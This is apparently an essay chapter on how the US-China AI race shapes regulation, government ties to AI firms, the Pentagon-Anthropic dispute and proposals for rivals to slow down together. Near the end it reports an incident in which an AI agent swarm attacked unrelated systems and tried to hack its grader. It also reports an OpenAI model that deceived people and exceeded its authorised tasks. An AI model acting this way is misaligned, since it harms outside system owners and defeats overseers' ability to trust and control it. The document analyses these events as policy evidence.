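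Three weeks later, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told budget officials to consider steering AI funding away from states with burdensome rules. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to check whether those rules interfered with the commission's work. Republicans then tried again in Congress to block state AI laws, through the annual defence bill, but dropped the provision in December, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* recounts.

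In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, Trump wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that "United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists three complaints about state laws. The first, and the only one that has much to do with speed, is that fifty different regimes make compliance hard, especially for start-ups. The other two are that some laws force ideological bias into models and that some reach beyond a state's borders.

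A president can't repeal a state law, so Trump's order used indirect means. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" laws would lose part of their federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. The order also asked for a draft federal law to override state ones, with exceptions for child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI.

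The laws that the administration has attacked since then have little to do with frontier models. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt with discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but Colorado had already postponed the act in August 2025, before the order.

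In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's. Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had by then repealed the law. In August the Justice Department filed in support of xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software, which makes fake nude pictures of real people (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). It is hard to see how banning such software would help China reach AGI. Colorado's law applied to employers and lenders who use AI, so someone who thinks the country that adopts AI fastest will win has more reason to oppose it, but that race is different from the race to AGI.

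As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws in general. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have come closest to a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their first draft, from June. Unlike the moratorium, the draft would have replaced the state laws it suspended with federal requirements for frontier developers. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares those state laws with the draft's proposals. LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

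In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a risk-based national framework. It would stop states from creating new duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and enforce their general laws. In November Trahan proposed going further, with "floor preemption", which would keep any state law that protects people better than the federal one. The bill is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so a ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them looks less likely than it did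 in 2025.

### The laws that passed anyway

While the federal government tried to stop states from regulating AI, three large states passed laws on frontier models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, the same month as Trump's order. Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. According to CSIS, all three laws impose the same core duties. A developer must assess whether its model could cause a catastrophe, take steps to prevent one, write those steps into a safety framework and publish at least an edited version. The threshold for a catastrophe is high, at more than 50 to 100 deaths, depending on the law, or more than a billion dollars in damage. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident.

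These laws passed partly because they require little that companies don't already do. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a tougher California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer state bills includes this requirement. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest models without considering whether they would be used in risky settings. He didn't cite China. Drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside audits, but the final versions didn't, though Illinois kept them. CSIS attributes this pattern to the influence of interested parties, including AI companies. In these cases, ordinary bargaining removed the provisions most likely to delay a release.

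The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Concerns about competitiveness have weakened other parts of the Act. In November 2025, in a package meant to help European companies compete, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It also justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready.

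On the day that Vance spoke in Paris, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. The Commission had prepared its plans before the speech, and it said it was withdrawing the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so the timing alone does not show that the speech influenced the decision.

### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

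Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, gives the reasoning behind American deregulation a name, the "Regulation Sacrifice". On this view, an extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring, so a country should win first and tidy up later. He doesn't argue about whether the race is real. He supposes that it is, and asks whether deregulation would then make a country safer. It would do so only if three assumptions held:

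1. **Durable lead.** A burst of deregulated speed produces a lead that rivals can't soon erase.
2. **Low drag.** Rules cost enough time or money to matter in the race, so removing them brings a real gain in speed.
3. **Net security benefit.** Being first adds more to security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away.

The first two are also premises of the argument for racing, and the third is the assumption that its supporters seldom state.

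Abiri argues against the first by citing the Arena benchmark, on which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The benchmark overstates how far China has caught up, because harder tests still show a gap of about eight months. His conclusion still holds, since eight months isn't a durable lead either.

On the third, he looks at three periods, borrowed from Dario Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. He argues that deregulation removes checks on cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, removes obstacles to biological weapons in the medium term, and leaves nobody able to control AGI in the long term. The strength of this argument depends on the rule. Requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders would make it harder for an attacker to obtain a virus, whichever country's model had designed it.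 But a Californian law on safety plans has no effect on an attacker who has downloaded a Chinese model.

Abiri sees a milder version of the same reasoning in Beijing. China's July 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a requirement in the draft that all such services be licensed, and Reuters called the result "far less onerous". The rules kept security assessments and political censorship. China's regulators seem to have allowed faster deployment where it didn't weaken the Party's control.

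### How much time rules cost

Abiri argues that the second assumption is false because good rules often speed up innovation. His best direct evidence about AI is mixed. A security assessment by Chinese regulators delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months, which is most of the American lead. But the delay shrank once companies knew what documents the regulators wanted. Eleven companies had approval within a month of the rules taking effect, most leading models then got approval in weeks, and regulators had registered 346 services by March 2025.

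The rest of his evidence comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator lets some firms test new products under its supervision, and this cut their authorisation time by 40 percent compared with its usual procedure. That doesn't show that firms move faster with a regulator than without one. IBM reported that data standards cut the time it took to clear outside data for use by 58 percent, but this clearance was internal paperwork, and IBM sells tools for AI governance. He also offers a survey as early evidence on AI regulation. In it, 57 percent of institutional investors named clear rules as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency.

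Abiri's example of American drug regulation only partly supports his argument. The median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress gave the regulator fixed deadlines and money from company fees. Clear procedures and enough staff plainly helped, but a well-run approval system still took almost ten months, which is longer than the American lead over China. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

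For Europe, he relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes the continent's weakness in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets, and only in small part to digital regulation. If she is right, Europe is poor evidence that regulation makes countries fall behind in technology.

A rule's effect on the race depends on whether it delays the release of models or slows research. Suppose the United States leads by eight months and a rule holds back every finished model for one month. If researchers keep working on the next model during that month, the lead in deployed models falls to seven months and stays there, however many models follow. If a rule instead slows research by 5 percent, the loss keeps growing, from 1.2 months after two years to 3 months after five years.

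The state laws on frontier models mainly require documents, and a company can write most of them while it builds the model. Illinois's audits will take longer. Miles Brundage found that outside testing in 2025 lasted from a few days to a few weeks, which suggests how much time a testing requirement might add. So the assumption that regulation causes significant delay doesn't hold for the rules American states have passed. It would hold for compulsory licensing with reviews as long as those for drugs, or for any rule that stopped training. People who cite competition with China as a reason not to regulate AI rarely say which kind of rule they mean.

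### Release rules with an exception for careless rivals

Companies' own rules can be stricter than the law. A company can promise to hold a model back, which no American state requires. But some of these promises depend on what rivals do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has said that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It says it would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

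Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar exception in 2025. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, since its share of the added risk would then be small. It would also press the US government to regulate. The third version, from February 2026, went further and dropped the promise not to train more capable models until Anthropic had adequate safeguards for them. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to keep such commitments alone while competitors were advancing rapidly.

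The reasoning behind these exceptions works for only some dangers. If one freely available model will already explain how to make a pathogen, a second adds little danger, because an attacker needs only one. But with models that act by themselves, each new one that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is another source of accidents, however many others there are.

OpenAI's exception covers any frontier developer, and the closest competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so the exceptions would remain in force even if talk of a race with China ended. A law that applied to every American developer would make the exceptions less necessary, though a company could still cite a Chinese rival to justify using one.

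OpenAI has also shown that a company can hold back during a race. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

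This is strong evidence against the idea that competition always overrides a company's release rules. OpenAI had close rivals and a date in its plans, and it still held the model back. Safety may not have been the only motive, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI had already had to publicly withdraw a version of GPT-4o. The delay was also fairly short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so OpenAI's customers waited perhaps a month longer for a new model. Nobody yet knows whether the company would wait six months while a competitor took its customers.

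### Public opinion

If the race frame made voters more tolerant of risk, it would weaken public caution, which underlies several of the other checks on deployment. In the best-known experiment on this question, published in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018. They told everyone that experts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China, then gave some people an argument for staying ahead, others a warning about the risk of war, and others an appeal to common humanity. The messages did little to change what people wanted. On the whole, respondents mildly favoured both more investment in military AI and cooperation with China to avoid an arms race.

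Zhang and Dafoe's experiment can't settle the matter, because they asked about military spending and cooperation, not about rules for companies. Every participant had read about an arms race, so there was no comparison group without that framing. The experiment also took place four years before ChatGPT was released.

After several years of race talk, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October 2026. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 percent preferred speed. Gallup ran that survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that the former Google chief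 Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen the United States against its rivals, so the think tank had no obvious interest in that result. Still, respondents gave up nothing by favouring rules, and neither pollster told them how many months of the American lead a rule might use up.

Public opposition has been better at protecting state laws than at producing a federal one. McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that members of Congress were expressing more willingness to regulate AI in September 2026. But that same month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) found that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on AI's effect on electricity bills.

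## Close ties between government and AI firms

Critics of the race argue that close ties between the government and the largest AI firms stop the government from acting as a check on them. A government that depends on a company may hesitate to restrain it, and the company may drop its own limits to keep the government's business. If the government earns money or prestige from the company's success, both can gain from faster deployment. The government can also lose knowledge when its experts leave for industry, and the secrecy of defence work can hide mistakes from people who might object.

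### Customer, sponsor and shareholder

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar agreements. These sums are small for companies of that size, but defence contractors also build the models into their own products, and Anthropic told the court that losing the Pentagon and its contractors could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The Pentagon also depends on Anthropic. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, he gave the Pentagon six months to do it.

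As a sponsor, the government provides land, power and permits. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centres, and Trump ordered faster permits for such projects. He went further on 24 November 2025, when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. The order directed the department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform, and to train AI models and agents on it for research. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. By late December, 24 organisations had signed agreements to take part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

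The Energy Department is both a partner of these companies and one of their examiners, because its nuclear weapons experts help test whether AI models could help someone build a bomb. An official who needs a company's help to meet a presidential deadline has a reason not to dwell on a bad test result. But nobody has shown that an official has done this, and joining the Genesis Mission doesn't exempt a company from any rule.

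The government also became a shareholder in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, when it took a stake of about 10 percent. The same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received 25 percent. Intel doesn't build frontier models, so the government's stake gives officials little reason to be lenient with a model developer. The Nvidia arrangement is more troubling because the Treasury now gains when officials relax export controls, which are supposed to protect the American lead.

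### People and campaign money

Staff move between government and the AI industry in both directions. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, worked at Scale AI between his two periods in government. David Sacks was a venture capitalist who needed ethics waivers because he and his firm still held technology investments. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels, including senior figures from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir. People with these backgrounds may share the industry's view of what counts as an unreasonable delay, even if they gain nothing personally.

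The loss of government staff to AI firms may matter more. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. A testing body can't easily match the salaries of the companies it tests, and each departure leaves it more reliant on what those companies tell it. But recruiting from industry can give the state knowledge it can't get any other way. Paul Christiano, who had led work on alignment at OpenAI, became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024.

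Money affects legislators more directly. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. The campaign group Leading the Future started in August 2025 with far more, over $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. A group like this needs to defeat only a few candidates, since others will notice. But New York passed the RAISE Act anyway, and the industry is divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

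### The national champion argument

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, has argued since 2023 that the largest firms use the contest with China to present themselves as national champions, companies whose success the government treats as the country's own. In its account, the firms say that only companies of their size can beat China, so an antitrust case or a privacy law against them would help China, and the public should help pay for their power and data centres. Once the armed forces and the wider economy rely on these firms, the government can't let them fail. On this view, the industry wants the state to protect it from competitors and from its own bad investments, as well as to deregulate it.

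Events in late 2025 support part of this. In October OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. In November its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" the financing of its chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and Sam Altman said OpenAI didn't want government guarantees. Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI, saying that if one company failed, others would take its place. OpenAI had more or less asked for a champion's privileges, so the refusal by Sacks, who has close ties to the industry, is some evidence against AI Now's last step, although it was easy to refuse while no large AI company was failing.

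The argument also treats the firms as one bloc. The government can favour some firms over others, and a company that falls out of favour may have its dependence on the state used against it.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy

On 9 January 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy for the department. He described military AI as a race that the fastest side will win, and told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. He wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing, certification, contracting rules and security approvals among the obstacles to clear, and arranged for officials to waive internal requirements that no statute imposes.

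Racing advocates seldom say openly that slowness is worse than weak safeguards, but Hegseth put that view in an instruction. It is harder to judge how much testing the 30-day target removes. Thirty days may be enough to repeat the outside tests that developers arrange before a release, but it is very short for learning how a model behaves in an armed military system. An official who wants more time now has to defend the request against a written policy.

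In a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth also required every Pentagon contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's contract terms did not allow all lawful uses.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic limits its models by training them to refuse some tasks, running monitoring software that can intervene when a user does something harmful, and making customers agree to a usage policy. It loosened all three limits considerably for Claude Gov, its version for national security users. The monitoring software could only record risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't see, and the usage policy allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But the policy always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks a target without a human decision.

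In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. His emails with Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the negotiations, stayed polite for three months, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

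On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he threatened either to declare the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without Anthropic's limits on its use. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since declaring the company a danger implies the government should avoid a product that it would otherwise compel Anthropic to supply as indispensable.

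Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, calling it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military supplier could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The formal finding of a supply chain risk came on 3 March, based on a four-page memo Michael had written the day before. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a revised contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

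The orders spread quickly through the government. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic, and the housing finance regulator, the State Department and the Treasury also stopped doing business with it. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the consequences of dealing with it.

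### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. In Washington, an appeals court panel refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed one company's financial interests against interference with military supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

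| | San Francisco (August) | Washington (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law that Congress wrote in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
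| Result | Designation and wider bans struck down | Exclusion from Pentagon systems upheld |

The difference between the laws explains much of the split. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas read "manipulate" to mean controlling something skilfully, with or without a bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older, narrower law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, taking the word to mean hostile acts carried out by deception because it appears in a list with sabotage and maliciously adding functions. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract.

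But the courts also disagreed about facts, which differences in wording don't explain. Anthropic argued that it can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, and can't change or switch off a model after delivering it. Lin noted that the government had nothing to contradict this, and that its lawyers had shifted from warning of a shutdown in mid-operation to warning that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Katsas answered that the Pentagon will need new versions, and that Anthropic decides in training what each will refuse to do. He pointed out that Claude had already refused requests from government users. In one of those cases, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

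The majority's worry that a model could refuse an order halfway through a battle is reasonable in general, but the remedy addresses it poorly. An "any lawful use" clause doesn't stop a company that can secretly train a model to disobey, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic differed in that the government no longer trusted it, which Michael's memo attributed partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports in the case identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

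Lin's account of the motive is more convincing. The two limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and raised no concern about its supply chain. Officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute became public. The appeal judges' view also has some support, because the penalties followed directly from the refusal to sign, and Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished.

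Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude in the department's systems, but Lin's decision blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

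### Punishment or purchasing?

The best case for the Pentagon is that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how a country fights. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) was the only group to file a brief on the government's side in Washington. Its lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". No commander would want to depend on calling a supplier for permission, and Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to do this, in real time, if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

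This is a good reason not to buy Claude. Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to go elsewhere, and Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to do so. But the government went well beyond that. A buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms doesn't normally forbid thousands of other companies to trade with it, or tell the housing finance regulator to stop using its products. The demand for "any lawful use" was a legitimate buyer setting terms, but the boycott and the government-wide ban were punishment. The exclusion that survives in Washington falls between the two. It covers only the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is the buyer's business, but it relies on labelling an American company a national security threat because of an open clause in its contract.

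Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, an industry association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves defence contractors unsure which of their ordinary licence terms are safe. Staff at OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion.

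The case only partly fits the critics' argument. They expect close ties to make the state lenient towards companies, but here the state was harsh with one. The government attacked limits that Anthropic had set itself, using the company's dependence on a large customer and on that customer's other suppliers. The limits concerned how the military could use a model, so removing them would not have sped up any release. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China when they announced the bans. The case is linked to the race by the January strategy, which put the "any lawful use" rule in a plan for winning a military race. Anthropic did not give way, which suggests that a rich company with other customers can keep a limit under heavy pressure, though a smaller firm that sold mainly to the Pentagon probably couldn't.

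### How closeness can strengthen a brake

Defenders of close ties can point out that the government knows things companies don't, especially about spies and weapons. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top secret clearance. Researchers at RAND concluded that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign government from stealing their models. Safeguards that depend on the developer no longer apply once a model is stolen, so better security is itself a check on deployment.

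A government customer can also insist on tests. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude Gov test each new version before approving it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. Outside defence, CAISI's access to new models depends partly on goodwill, because its testing agreements are voluntary. That goodwill continued despite the events of February. Anthropic briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before letting anyone outside the company use it, and in April, while the government was calling Anthropic a security risk in court, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began deploying the model.

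Close contact with AI firms can even help the state stop a release. Officials who knew what Mythos could do were better able to restrict it, as they did with export controls in June. A government that learned about such a model from press reports would have acted later or not at all.

But officials can use the same power for other ends. The supply chain laws were also meant to let officials stop security risks, and Lin found that Hegseth had used one to retaliate against a critic. If companies expect the government to use what it learns against them, they will tell it less. Close ties seem most likely to help where a statute defines what officials may demand and a court can examine their reasons. The voluntary testing agreements largely lack these safeguards.

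### What a single state project would need

The closest tie of all would be a Manhattan Project for AGI, in which the state became the developer. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how to make one less dangerous. She takes no position on whether it is a good idea or likely to happen. She assumes that the US government has brought AGI development under its direct control, perhaps by using the Defense Production Act to take up so much computing power that nobody else can train a frontier model. Her seven safety features are:

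1. **Information escalation.** Technical staff must report dangerous abilities to the leadership, with an emergency channel and protection for dissenters.
2. **Pause protocols.** Work stops at set risk thresholds, and both staff and leaders can call an emergency halt.
3. **Board oversight.** Congress gives a board of technical experts binding power over decisions such as training a new model.
4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** A team separate from the people managing the risks estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
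5. **A geopolitics division.** Specialists follow rivals' progress and plan for theft, military threats and attempts to seize power from within.
6. **A verification project.** Engineers develop ways to check whether countries are keeping to a future agreement, for example with controls built into chips.
7. **An automated research plan.** The board decides how far AI systems may take over the research itself.

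Under the first feature, staff would report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. The thresholds for reporting would be lower than those for a pause, which leaves time to decide. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse borrows from CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

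She drew up the list partly from semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Interviews are a sensible way to collect ideas about a project that doesn't exist, but they can't show whether the ideas would work or how much delay they would cause. People who work on AI safety are also more likely than generals or budget officials to favour a strong board. The features rely on measurements that nobody can yet make well, such as the probability that a model will escape control. Still, the list is a useful standard for judging the congressional commission's 2024 proposal, which contained none of the seven features.

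### One project or several companies

A single project could move faster by pooling chips and researchers, and no domestic rival could overtake it during a pause. But a merger on this scale would take months that the United States can hardly spare, and officials might choose one technical approach and be wrong, while competing companies try several. In formal models of a race, two hostile national projects can also be more dangerous than several commercial rivals.

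A state project would probably protect its models better from theft, but it would also hide its mistakes from the public. Chessen and Martell argue that secret, centralised development would put power in a few hands and feed public suspicion of AI more than anything else would. Companies also keep secrets, including their strongest unreleased models, but they eventually sell what they build, and millions of users then find faults that the developer missed. In a classified programme, staff with security clearances would have to find those faults. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting these staff object anonymously through a representative, which might have helped Joseph Rotblat at Los Alamos.

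A state project's accountability depends largely on whether its expert board could refuse an order. If the president could dismiss the board's members at will, its binding authority would last only until the first serious disagreement. Voters could still remove the president, whereas they can't remove Sam Altman, and private companies answer mainly to investors and customers. But those companies are separate from the government. In a single state project, Amodei would have been one of Hegseth's subordinates. Because Anthropic was a separate company, it could refuse Hegseth in 2026, publish its reasons and take him to court, where his officials had to produce their memos and emails.

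## Can rivals slow down together?

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon on its own, but no single company can slow the whole industry. Advocates of racing conclude that restraint is futile because somebody else will always carry on. If the race is an assurance game, that conclusion is only a guess about what the others will do. The guess was tested in autumn 2026, when the heads of the leading American AI companies said publicly that they wanted to go slower.

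### What joint restraint needs

Rivals need four things to slow down together:

1. **A shared wish to slow.** Each of them has to prefer joint restraint to a race.
2. **Verification.** Each has to be able to check that the others are keeping their word. This is hard in AI because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one without anybody outside knowing.
3. **Freedom from antitrust law.** American law punishes competitors who agree to hold back a product, and a joint slowdown can look like exactly that.
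4. **A response to defectors.** Someone has to be able to punish a rival that speeds up, or at least stop it from profiting.

Congress could by law set one limit for all American AI companies, require inspections and fine violators, though it couldn't make the companies want to slow down. No authority stands above the United States and China, so they would have to check on each other and deal with cheating themselves.

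### Amodei's September essay

Dario Amodei started the debate on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing model improvement. One is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. Amodei calls this recursive self-improvement and fears that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

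The other reason is an incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download. In Amodei's account, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Individual agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to hack into the "grader" that scored its work. Amodei cites an investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worries that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

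That forecast is Amodei's guess. The worry behind it is based on more than one case, since Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their tests. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times later reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This fits the critics' claim that racing companies take less care, although it doesn't show that the executives dismissed the warnings because of rivalry.

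Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two of work on alignment, before models become critically powerful, could greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't want training to stop, but he does want outsiders to confirm that companies have taken enough time to make their models safe. His plan has three steps:

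1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever its rivals did.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
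3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and with due regard for how hard it is to verify compliance.

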